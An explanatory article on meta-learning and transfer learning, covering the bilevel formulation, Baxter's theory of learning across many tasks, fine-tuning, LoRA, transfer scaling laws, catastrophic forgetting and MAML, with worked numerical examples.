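# Meta-learning, transfer learning and learning to learn: how software can improve its own learning

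## What it means for software to learn how to learn

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the part of machine learning in which a system trains across many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Ordinary machine learning starts each task from scratch and uses a learning procedure written by people to produce a solution to that one task. In meta-learning, the system learns part of this procedure from its training tasks, then uses the procedure to turn data from a new task into a solution.

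*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) starts with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of learning, which is that an algorithm learns if its performance at a task improves with experience. It then cites Tom Schaul and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2010 defined meta-learning as using experience to change a learning algorithm so that the modified learner is better than the original "at learning from additional experience". A program that gets better at chess by playing it has learned, but it has meta-learned only if it can now learn another game faster than it would have before.

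### Weights, losses and rewards

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some data, and training changes the weights to reduce the loss. The usual method is gradient descent. The training program uses calculus to compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction and repeats the process. The optimizer, of which Adam is the best-known example, is the part of training that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Its step size and similar settings are called hyperparameters, and people traditionally choose them before training starts.

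A network can reach a low loss on its training data by memorizing the examples, so developers hold some data back to check how it handles new ones. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe a classifier that tells cats from dogs. It trains on 80% of the pictures, with 10% used for validation to track progress and 10% for a final test. Even a perfect score on that test doesn't show whether the classifier can tell cats from horses, because the data contained no horses.

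In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error instead of from labelled examples. It observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a reward, a number that is higher for better outcomes. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. Hoppmann and Scholz give the example of a racing game in which the reward is one at the finish line and zero everywhere else, with later rewards discounted so that a faster finish counts for more.

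### Why a way of learning has to fit its tasks

Any finite set of examples is consistent with more than one explanation, and those explanations can make different predictions about new cases. A learner therefore has to favour some explanations over others, and whatever makes it do so is its inductive bias. This can include the shape of the network, the features people feed into it, the optimizer, and a preference for simple answers.

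Binz and colleagues illustrate this with insects. A biologist discovers a new species, measures three specimens at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next one. The average is 14.3 cm. But if the mean lengths of all insect species centre on 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm, then the new species' mean is probably a little lower than the three specimens suggest. Bayes' rule, the formula for combining prior beliefs with evidence, puts the best guess at 13.8 cm, an improvement that comes entirely from knowledge about other species.

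No single bias works well on every problem. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no classification problems. For example, if four objects are each labelled 0 or 1, there are 16 possible labellings. Once a learner has seen three of the labels, two labellings remain, one with a 0 for the last object and one with a 1. Averaged over both, any guess is right half the time. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version for any number of labels. With ten labels, every algorithm is wrong 90% of the time on average.

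In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reject the view, often drawn from these theorems, that no general way of learning exists and that an expert must fit a learner to each problem by hand. The theorems give every conceivable labelling equal weight, and almost all of those labellings are noise. Goldblum and colleagues measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A random string of bits has at most about a one in half a million chance of having a description 20 bits shorter than itself, whereas real datasets compress heavily. Goldblum and colleagues also turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, and trained small image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted well even though the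 images lacked the spatial structure that such networks exploit in photographs, so some bias evidently carries across very different kinds of data.

The same paper includes a calculation showing that a program can automatically choose a learner from a very large number of candidates and still estimate the winner's error reliably. If the program tries 100 million models on a problem and keeps whichever does best on 20,000 validation examples, there is a probability above 99% that the winner's error on fresh test data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its validation error. This is possible because the data needed for a reliable choice grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. However, the calculation assumes that the validation examples come from the problem at hand, and it gives no assurance about the next problem.

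The no-free-lunch theorems imply that one way of learning can beat another only over some range of tasks, so anyone who wants to improve a way of learning has to say which range. In meta-learning, this range is the task distribution, which is a collection of tasks together with how often each one occurs.

### The two loops

Most meta-learning has two nested processes. The inner loop learns one task from that task's data. The outer loop, which is slower, changes how the inner loop learns and judges each change by how well the inner loop then does. Write $\theta$ for the weights that the inner loop adjusts, and $\omega$ for the meta-parameters, the aspects of learning that the outer loop may alter. Each task $i$ comes with training data and with separate validation data. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, write meta-training, the running of the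 outer loop, essentially as follows:

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}^{\text{meta}}\left(\theta_i^*(\omega),\ \omega,\ D_i^{\text{val}}\right)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta_i^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}^{\text{task}}\left(\theta,\ \omega,\ D_i^{\text{train}}\right)$$

"Arg min" means the value that makes an expression smallest. In the lower line, the inner loop finds the weights that best fit the training data of task $i$ for a given $\omega$. The upper line finds the $\omega$ that gives these weights the lowest total loss over $M$ tasks, measured on validation data that the inner loop did not use. If the tasks are a random sample from the task distribution, that total divided by $M$ estimates the expected loss on a new task. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because one minimization is nested inside another.

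The insects make a complete small example. Let each species be a task, with three specimens as training data and a fourth for validation. The inner loop has a single weight $\theta$, the estimated mean length of the species, and it minimizes

$$(x_1-\theta)^2 + (x_2-\theta)^2 + (x_3-\theta)^2 + \lambda\,(\theta - c)^2 .$$

The first three terms pull the estimate towards the measurements $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. The last pulls it towards a default length $c$, with a strength of $\lambda$. The meta-parameters $\omega$ are the pair $(c, \lambda)$, and a little algebra gives the inner loop's answer:

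$$\theta = \frac{x_1+x_2+x_3+\lambda c}{3+\lambda}.$$

If the outer loop starts from the poor settings $c = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, the inner loop returns 10.75 cm for specimens of 16, 12 and 15 cm. If the fourth specimen measures 14 cm, the squared error is about 10.6. The outer loop computes this error for many species and adjusts $c$ and $\lambda$ to reduce the total. Given enough species, it arrives at $c = 10$ and $\lambda = 4/9$, which is the variance within a species divided by the variance between species. The estimate for the new species is now 13.8 cm, the same as the Bayesian answer, without anyone having specified how long insects usually are.

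This helps most when data is scarce. With one specimen per species, the learned settings cut the average squared error of the estimated mean from 4 to about 2.8 square centimetres, compared with relying on the measurement alone. With three specimens the error falls from 1.33 to 1.16, and with a hundred there is practically no difference. The settings can also do harm. Given a single 30 cm specimen from a group of giant insects, the trained learner produces an estimate of about 24 cm. Its meta-generalization, meaning how well a learned way of learning works on tasks unlike those used in meta-training, is poor here. Hospedales and colleagues use the term meta-overfitting for cases where what the outer loop learned on its training tasks fails to help on the target tasks. They describe the problem as relatively common, especially where the training tasks are few.

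Image recognition uses the same arrangement as a standard test of few-shot learning, or learning from a handful of examples. In the "2-way 1-shot" tasks that Hoppmann and Scholz describe, the learner gets one labelled picture of each of two animals, such as a cat and a horse, and must then sort further pictures of those two. Meta-training runs over many such pairs. A fair evaluation must use different pictures for learning and scoring within each task, and must keep some tasks out of meta-training. During the final test, $\omega$ stays fixed and only the weights for each task adapt.

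In practice, the inner loop rarely reaches the true minimum in the formula and may take only a few steps of gradient descent. Some meta-learners have no explicit inner minimization. Instead, a network reads a task's training data and produces its predictions in one pass, because all the computationally intensive optimization happens beforehand, in meta-training. Binz and colleagues used this approach to train a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time and keeps a running memory of them, on sequences of insect lengths. Its predictions closely matched the Bayesian ones, and its weights did not change after meta-training. Systems also differ in what $\omega$ contains, which may be a learning rate, the weights from which the inner loop starts (as in MAML, a method from 2017), the loss function, or an entire learning algorithm.

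### What carries over from one task to the next

Researchers use the related terms loosely. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) treats learning to learn as closely related to transfer learning and multi-task learning, since in each, experience with some tasks speeds up the learning of others. The three differ in what they carry from one task to another, and in whether its value for learning has been tested.

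Transfer learning reuses what a network learned on one task or body of data to learn another with less data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common method, which is to train a network on a first task, carry its weights over, and briefly fine-tune them by continuing training on the new data. The first phase minimizes only the loss on the first task. No outer loop measures how useful the weights are for other tasks, so any such usefulness is a by-product.

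In multi-task learning, a network trains on several related tasks together, with the aim of doing well on that fixed set. The tasks share some of the network's weights, so each can benefit from features that the others helped to form. Meta-learning aims to do well on tasks the system has not seen, and it carries over whatever settings $\omega$ contains. The outer loop selects these settings by letting an inner loop learn with them and checking the result. Hospedales and colleagues distinguish meta-learning by this explicit objective, which measures how well the system learns.

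Other definitions are broader or stricter. Under an older one by Sebastian Thrun, a system learns to learn if its performance on a family of tasks improves with the number of tasks it has seen, which also includes transfer and multi-task learning. *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) is far stricter. It reserves "true" meta-learning for systems that can rewrite their own learning algorithm in any computable way, so only tuning hyperparameters does not qualify. Much of what the field calls meta-learning would fail that standard. Requiring an explicit objective is more practical for judging experiments, because one can check what quantity the outer loop minimized and over which set of tasks.

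### Origins

The psychologist Harry Harlow introduced the phrase "learning to learn" in 1949. Its history in software usually starts with Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). Schmidhuber argued that a small number of algorithms could not capture the essence of learning, and that a system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. Part of the thesis used genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by variation and selection, to search for better genetic programming methods, with further levels above that. The results were modest, and Schmidhuber acknowledged that the experiments showed no concrete cases of self-reference and that the computers of the day were clearly too weak to make any likely.

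In the early 1990s, Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier chose a narrower target, the rule by which a connection between neurons changes. In *Learning a synaptic learning rule*, they treated this rule as a function with its own parameters. Many neurons shared the rule, and it used only locally available information. Gradient descent or a genetic algorithm could fit the parameters while networks used the rule to learn tasks. In present-day terms, this is an outer loop whose $\omega$ is the rule for updating the weights.

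Thrun focused on the series of tasks that a robot or program faces over long use. In experiments on object recognition, methods that carried knowledge from earlier tasks to later ones generalized more accurately from less data. Thrun and Pratt's *Learning to Learn* (1998) then introduced a book devoted to the field. This work responds to a limitation described in a survey by Vilalta and Drissi. An ordinary learner run again on the same data produces the same hypothesis, however badly that hypothesis performed.

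In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and two colleagues used gradient descent to meta-train an LSTM, a recurrent network that can hold information over many steps. By Schmidhuber's account, this produced a fast learning algorithm for whole classes of functions, such as all quadratic functions of two variables. The network learned each new function through changes in its memory, while its weights stayed fixed.

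### How many tasks, and how many examples

Jonathan Baxter worked out a theory of when experience with many tasks should pay off, in a line of research that goes back to a doctoral thesis of 1995. An ordinary learner picks one function out of a hypothesis space, the set of functions open to it. The learner that Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, analyses has to pick the space itself. It receives $m$ examples from each of $n$ tasks, which an environment supplies at random, and looks for a space $\mathcal{H}$ that minimizes

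$$\text{er}_Q(\mathcal{H}) = \int \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \text{er}_P(h)\, dQ(P).$$

Here $P$ is a task, $Q$ is the distribution the tasks are drawn from, and $\text{er}_P(h)$ is the error of the function $h$ on task $P$. The formula takes the error of the best function in the space for each task and averages that error over tasks drawn from $Q$. This is a more generous measure than the bilevel formula, which uses the error of the function that an inner loop actually finds from limited data.

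Baxter proves that if the number of tasks $n$ and the number of examples per task $m$ are both large enough, a space that works well on the training tasks will, with high probability, also contain good solutions to new tasks from the same environment. For neural networks in which all tasks share a set of features, the number of examples needed from each task grows no faster than $a + b/n$, up to a constant factor. Here $a$ is the number a task would require if the right features were already known, and $b$ measures how complex the possible sets of features are. If $a = 10$, $b = 10{,}000$ and the constant is ignored, one task alone requires about 10,010 examples, 100 tasks require 110 each, and 10,000 tasks require 11 each. The total still rises, from 10,010 for one task to 11,000 for 100, but each task requires fewer examples. The next task also requires fewer, because the features have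 already been learned.

How much learning several tasks together helps depends on how much the tasks share. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020), another of Baxter's papers, describes cases ranging from no improvement to one where the number of examples needed per task shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tasks. The number falls fastest when the shared features take many examples to learn and each task adds only a little of its own. Handwriting comes close to this. Baxter and Peter Bartlett trained a measure of similarity between images on 400 Japanese characters, then successfully used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 new ones.

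Because $a + b/n$ is an upper bound, it does not by itself prove that many tasks are better than one. Baxter gives a matching lower bound for yes-or-no features. The theorem also concerns only average error, so if the average over an environment is 2%, as many as a fifth of its tasks could still have an error of 10% or more. It covers only new tasks from the same environment, so it guarantees nothing for a learner that meets giant insects.

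### Better at a task, better at learning, better at improving learning

Saying that software "improves itself" can mean three different things. The software may get better at a task, which a rising score on that task is enough to show. It may get better at learning, so that it needs fewer examples or less computation to reach a given score on unfamiliar tasks. Showing this requires testing it on tasks outside meta-training and comparing it with a good method designed by hand. Or it may get better at improving learning, which requires an experiment with at least two rounds, where the later round goes better because of what the earlier one produced.

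The insect program achieves the first two. Each specimen sharpens the estimate for its species, and each species sharpens the defaults $c$ and $\lambda$. But its outer loop searches no better after a million species than it did at the start. Hospedales and colleagues compare the two loops to a leader and a follower, because the inner loop works under $\omega$ and cannot change it. People, in turn, wrote the outer loop, chose the tasks and decided what to measure. One could add a third loop to tune the outer one, but the third loop would not itself improve, and neither would a fourth added to tune the third.

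Self-improvement is recursive only when a system gets better at improving how it learns, because each round then leaves it more capable of producing the next. In his thesis, Schmidhuber pursued this by letting learning strategies work on themselves instead of adding a separate level above them. The later Gödel machine takes the idea to its limit. It is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite useful. Recursion does not guarantee acceleration, because the remaining improvements may become harder to find more quickly than the system gets better at finding them. If each round brings half the gain of the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice that of the first round.

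## Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Fine-tuning is the usual form of transfer learning. A network is first pretrained on a large and broad body of data, then trained further on a smaller dataset for a new task. Pretraining takes the most computation, but one pretrained network can serve many later tasks. Fine-tuning reuses what the network learned in pretraining by starting from its weights, which are much better than random ones. It doesn't change how the network learns, since it uses the same kind of update rule, with an optimizer and hyperparameters that people chose.

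Language models suit this approach well. They learn to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it, and there is far more unlabelled text than labelled data. Predicting words well requires some grasp of grammar, tone and subject matter, which many later tasks also need.

### From old features to a new task

A deep network processes its input in layers. Each layer uses the output of the layer below to compute features, which are numbers that measure properties of the input. In an image network, the first layer typically responds to edges and blobs of colour, and the last gives one score per category.

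Suppose a developer has a network that sorts photographs into 500 categories and wants one that sorts X-rays into two. The developer copies the weights, replaces the last layer with a new one that has two outputs and random weights, and trains the network on labelled X-rays. The main choice is how many of the copied weights to let change. If they all stay frozen, only the new layer learns, which takes little computation and limits overfitting on a small dataset. If they all change, the features can adapt to X-rays, but this takes more data. A developer who fine-tunes a language model to write better answers can keep the last layer, because the output is still text.

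In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested which layers carry over to new categories. They randomly split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other half of the categories. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped slightly with three copied layers and more clearly with four to seven.

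Part of this drop came from separating neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other during the original training. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from a network that had trained on the same categories. Accuracy still fell when they cut the network in the middle, because the new upper layers could not recover their predecessors' fit with the copied layers. This caused most of the loss at layers three to five. At layers six and seven, the main cause was that the features had become too specific to the old categories.

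Both problems disappeared when the copied layers could also change during training. The resulting networks were on average 1.6% more accurate than networks trained only on the target half, and 2.1% more accurate if they kept at least five copied layers. Control networks trained for the same total time, but only on the target half, did not improve in this way. Frozen features transferred less well when one half held man-made objects and the other natural ones.

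### How many labelled examples pretraining saves

Fine-tuning was routine for images before it worked reliably for text. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, argued that the idea of fine-tuning text models was sound and that the training method was at fault. Their method, ULMFiT, has three stages. A recurrent network first learns to predict words in 28,595 Wikipedia articles. It then keeps learning to predict words, now in text from the target task, such as film reviews. Finally, it gets new output layers and learns to classify the texts.

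Howard and Ruder found that updating all the layers at once in the last stage could destroy what the network had learned. They therefore trained only the top layer at first, then began training the next layer down after each pass through the data. They also divided the learning rate by 2.6 at each step down, since the lower layers hold more general features.

With 100 labelled examples, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on 10 times as many for film reviews and 20 times as many for news articles. The paper's better-known result, matching a network trained on 100 times as much data, also required 50,000 unlabelled film reviews for the second stage. Pretraining helped less when more labelled examples were available. It cut the error from 10.7% to 5.7% on a set of about 5,500 questions, but only from 5.5% to 5.4% on 120,000 news articles.

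### LoRA: training a small addition

Updating every weight produces a new full-size network for each task. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion weights, each copy takes up 350 gigabytes. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by freezing the pretrained weights and training a small addition to them.

A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W_0$, which has $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the output $h$ to

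$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx.$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the addition. The rank $r$ is small. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, and $B$ starts at zero, so at first the network behaves exactly as it did before.

In GPT-3, one such matrix is 12,288 by 12,288 and holds 150,994,944 weights. At rank 4, $A$ and $B$ together hold $4 \times (12{,}288 + 12{,}288) = 98{,}304$ weights, or one trained weight for every 1,536 in the original. But the addition can depend on only four combinations of the layer's 12,288 inputs.

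By adapting only some of GPT-3's matrices in this way, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each task to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions then need about 354 gigabytes of storage instead of 35 terabytes. After training, the developer can add the product $BA$, suitably scaled, to $W_0$, so the network runs no slower than before. On a standard set of language tests, RoBERTa-large averaged 89.0 with 0.8 million trained weights and 88.9 with all 355 million. A very limited change can evidently be enough to adapt a good network to a new task. LoRA restricts which changes are possible, and Adam still computes them.

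### Measuring transfer in units of data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, expressed the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. They pretrained language models of many sizes on ordinary text and fine-tuned them on programs in the language Python. They also trained models of the same sizes on Python alone. The effective data transferred, $D_T$, is the additional Python that a model without pretraining would need to reach the same loss. When fine-tuning data was scarce, it followed a power law:

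$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\,\alpha}\,N^{\,\beta}, \qquad k = 1.9\times10^4,\quad \alpha = 0.18,\quad \beta = 0.38.$$

Here $D_F$ is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and $N$ is the number of weights, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in LoRA.)

For a model with 100 million weights fine-tuned on one million characters of Python, the formula gives a $D_T$ of about 250 million characters, so pretraining is worth roughly 250 times the data the developer has. With ten million characters, $D_T$ rises to only about 380 million, or 38 times the data. Making the model ten times larger multiplies $D_T$ by 2.4, about as much as a hundredfold increase in the Python data would. These values come from a fitted curve, and individual cases can lie far from it. For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters,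 Hernandez and colleagues measured a multiplier of about 1,000, whereas the formula gives about 475.

The pretraining data matters too. When half of it was programs in other languages, $k$ rose to $2.1\times10^5$ and $\alpha$ fell to 0.096, while $\beta$ stayed the same. In the example with one million characters, $D_T$ becomes about 870 million. Hernandez and colleagues interpret a smaller $\alpha$ as a sign that the pretraining and fine-tuning data are more similar.

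More pretraining on the same text cannot fully make up for the difference between the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, a 2024 paper on a model with 2.8 billion weights, includes a term called the "transfer gap" in its formula. This term remains no matter how long pretraining lasts, and it limits how efficiently the model can learn from the fine-tuning data.

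### When pretraining stops helping

The power law covers only cases where fine-tuning data is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues define scarce as no more than a tenth of the data a model would need to reach 99% of the performance it could achieve with unlimited Python. With far more data than that, pretraining hurt small models. Networks with one million weights did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python, and the pretrained ones failed to catch up even with far more. They call this ossification, because the weights seem to lose their ability to learn from new data. They did not test whether better hyperparameters would have fixed it.

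A similar crossover occurs in larger models. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of building a two-billion-weight model for a single language. Fine-tuning a multilingual model gave better results at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the language. Few tasks come with that much data, so fine-tuning a pretrained model remains the better choice for most developers.

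Longer pretraining can also make a network harder to adapt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version was up to 3% worse at following them and about 2% worse on a test of science questions. The versions came from a single training run and so differed in their final learning rates, which could have affected the result. But in smaller models trained without this difference, changing the weights by a fixed amount, even with random noise, did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. Springer and colleagues did not see longer pretraining worsen results after fine-tuning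 in models with seven billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

Negative transfer means that learning one task makes a network worse at learning another. Longpre and colleagues measured it between languages by dividing a model's training equally between two of them. The second language contributes nothing if this model needs exactly twice as many tokens as a one-language model to reach the same loss in the target language, and does harm if the model needs more. Urdu and Pashto showed strong negative transfer with every other language in the comparison. On average, languages with the same script interfered with each other less than languages with different scripts.

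However, resemblance to the test task is generally a weak guide to whether a dataset will help. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) compared how similar the fine-tuning texts were to the test tasks with how much the models improved, and found a correlation of 0.112, too small to distinguish from chance. Developers usually have to fine-tune on a dataset to find out whether it helps.

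### Catastrophic forgetting

Fine-tuning overwrites weights that older abilities depend on, and the new loss function does nothing to protect those abilities. This damage is called catastrophic forgetting. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) tested 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, such as translation and judging the tone of a text, and found that fine-tuning on one task generally lowered performance on the other. The decline was larger when both tasks relied on the same parts of the network. Freezing the shared parts recovered some of the lost performance.

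How much a model forgets depends on the training and on how researchers measure forgetting. A model that forgets one fact and learns another keeps the same average score. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly after it. They also corrected for guessing, since two rounds of random answers to yes-or-no questions would make a quarter of the questions look forgotten. Across almost 30 combinations of models and training methods, forgetting was mostly low to moderate. Larger models usually forgot less, while models fine-tuned on narrow programming data forgot a lot.

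Some of that apparent forgetting happened because the model failed to use knowledge it still had. For example, some models trained for programming put the answer to an ordinary question inside code. But these tests may miss other losses. *CapTrack* (2026) found that most earlier studies covered only a small part of what language models can do, and rarely looked at how the models behave in conversation.

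In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a model with three billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. Some copies learned by imitating written answers, and others by reinforcement learning, in which the model tried its own answers and received a reward for correct ones. At equal skill on the new task, the copies trained by imitation had forgotten much more of the model's earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from those of the original model, which explained about 71% of the variation. Reinforcement learning tends to keep this distance small because it works with answers the model already gives. In a small test with images of digits, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the network was trained to imitate the correct answers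 closest to its existing outputs.

Reinforcement learning may not always cause less forgetting. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting under both methods, although they compared finished models that differed in many other ways. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) again found less forgetting with reinforcement learning in a model with three billion weights, but the model also learned the new task more slowly.

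Developers can mix some of the old data into the new, which greatly reduced forgetting in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026). However, a small model pretrained on a very large dataset may have no room for new information without overwriting something, according to the same paper. Developers can also adjust the learning rate. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper limit on the forgetting in each step, proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate can double without raising this limit. The paper's schedule therefore takes small steps while the loss is high and larger ones later.

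### Why better features leave the learning procedure unchanged

Gradient descent, in its simplest form, repeats the step

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss. Pretraining supplies a better $\theta_0$. The rule for getting from one set of weights to the next comes from the developer, as it did before.

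A better starting point can still save a great deal of work. Suppose a pretrained network already has a feature whose value rises when a writer approves of something. To classify film reviews, the network only has to learn how much weight to give this feature and what threshold to use, and a few dozen reviews may be enough. A network with random weights must first learn which combinations of words express approval. In Baxter's bound of $a + b/n$ examples per task, $b$ reflects the examples needed to learn the features, and pretraining has already done much of that learning. But if a task needs features that the network lacks, gradient descent has to build them from the new data, and the old weights may hinder this.

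Pretraining, however, does not measure how well the network will learn later. In the OLMo results, the model kept getting better at predicting text while its performance after fine-tuning got worse. An outer loop that fine-tuned each version and scored the result would have favoured the earlier one. MAML uses such a score to search for starting weights.

In ordinary fine-tuning, people select the data, decide which layers to freeze, set the learning rate and notice when old abilities disappear. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes learning in current AI systems as "outsourced" to human experts. That description leaves out what a model can learn from its prompt while its weights stay fixed, and newer systems such as SEAL write some of their own training material. It does fit the remedies for forgetting, all of which researchers designed.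 Repeated rounds of ordinary fine-tuning change a network's features and may remove some of its abilities, but they don't improve the method used to change its weights.

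## MAML: learning a starting point for learning

Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML) trains a network's starting weights so that a few steps of gradient descent on a new task give good results. Unlike pretraining, it optimizes those weights for the network's performance after fine-tuning. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the method, which Hoppmann and Scholz call the first landmark of gradient-based meta-learning. "Model-agnostic" means the method works with any model that learns by gradient descent, so the same algorithm can train an image classifier or a controller for a simulated robot.

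### The algorithm

In MAML, the meta-parameters $\omega$ are the weights from which the inner loop starts. Because they are ordinary weights, $\theta$ can stand for them, and $\theta_i'$ for the weights after learning task $i$. Meta-training begins with a random $\theta$ and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the task distribution.
2. For each task, compute the gradient of the loss on a few training examples and take one step from $\theta$, with step size $\alpha$: $\ \theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)$.
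3. Measure the loss of $\theta_i'$ on different examples from the same task.
4. Add up these losses and move $\theta$, with step size $\beta$, in the direction that lowers the total: $\ \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{val}}(\theta_i')$.

Step 2, the inner loop, is very brief fine-tuning. MAML uses the adapted weights only to compute a score, then discards them and starts the next round from the shared $\theta$. After meta-training, a developer with a new task runs only the inner loop, for as many steps as seem useful.

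People choose the rest, including the number of inner steps and usually $\alpha$. As in the insect example, the outer loop makes the inner loop better at learning but does not itself improve.

### Differentiating through a step of learning

Step 4 needs the gradient with respect to $\theta$ of losses that step 3 measured at $\theta_i'$. The program therefore has to work out how a change in the starting weights would change the adapted ones. For one inner step, the chain rule of calculus gives

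$$\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{val}}(\theta_i') = (I - \alpha H_i)\, g_i .$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the validation loss at the adapted weights, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at $\theta$, which describes how that loss's gradient changes with the weights. For a network with a million weights, $H_i$ has a trillion entries. The program doesn't have to build this matrix because it only needs the product $H_i g_i$, which takes one extra backward pass through the network.

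The factor $I - \alpha H_i$ measures how much of a change in the starting point remains after the inner step. An example with a single weight $\theta$ shows why this matters. One task has the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, with its minimum at 0. Another has the loss $\tfrac12\cdot 9(\theta-10)^2$, with its minimum at 10 and nine times the curvature. The inner step size is 0.1.

Ordinary joint training minimizes the sum of the two losses. The minimum satisfies $\theta + 9(\theta - 10) = 0$, which gives $\theta = 9$. This is close to 10 because the loss with its minimum there is steeper.

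MAML first asks where an inner step leads. On the task with its minimum at 0, a step takes the weight from $\theta$ to $0.9\theta$ and so removes only a tenth of the error. On the steeper task, a step removes nine tenths of the error. The losses after one step are

$$\tfrac12(0.9\,\theta)^2 = 0.405\,\theta^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12\cdot 9\,\bigl(0.1(\theta-10)\bigr)^2 = 0.045\,(\theta-10)^2 .$$

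Minimizing their sum means solving $0.81\,\theta + 0.09(\theta-10) = 0$, which gives $\theta = 1$. MAML starts close to the solution of the task where learning is slower, because a single step covers most of the distance to the other task's solution. Before any learning, the mean loss is 182.5 from MAML's start, against 22.5 from joint training's, but after one step it is 2.0 against 16.4.

Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, worked out when this advantage is large for linear models whose tasks form a slow group and a fast group. Given a clear difference in speed and enough examples for the inner step, the avoidable error after joint training is about

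$$1 + \frac{R^2}{r_H}$$

times the avoidable error after MAML. $R$ is the distance between the centres of the two groups' solutions, and $r_H$ is the variance of the slow tasks' solutions. If the slow tasks have widely scattered solutions, no start is close to all of them and MAML gains almost nothing. It also gains nothing if all tasks learn equally fast. In the example, equal steepness would lead both methods to $\theta = 5$.

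### FOMAML and Reptile

First-order MAML, or FOMAML, leaves out the second derivatives. It computes the gradient at the adapted weights and applies it to the starting weights, treating the factor $I - \alpha H_i$ as the identity. In the example, the two tasks then contribute gradients of $0.9\,\theta$ and $0.9(\theta - 10)$, which sum to zero at $\theta = 5$. The method still accounts for where the inner step leads, but not for how little the starting point matters to the fast task.

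| Method | Start | Mean loss before the inner step | Mean loss after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 9 | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| FOMAML | 5 | 62.5 | 5.6 |
| MAML | 1 | 182.5 | 2.0 |

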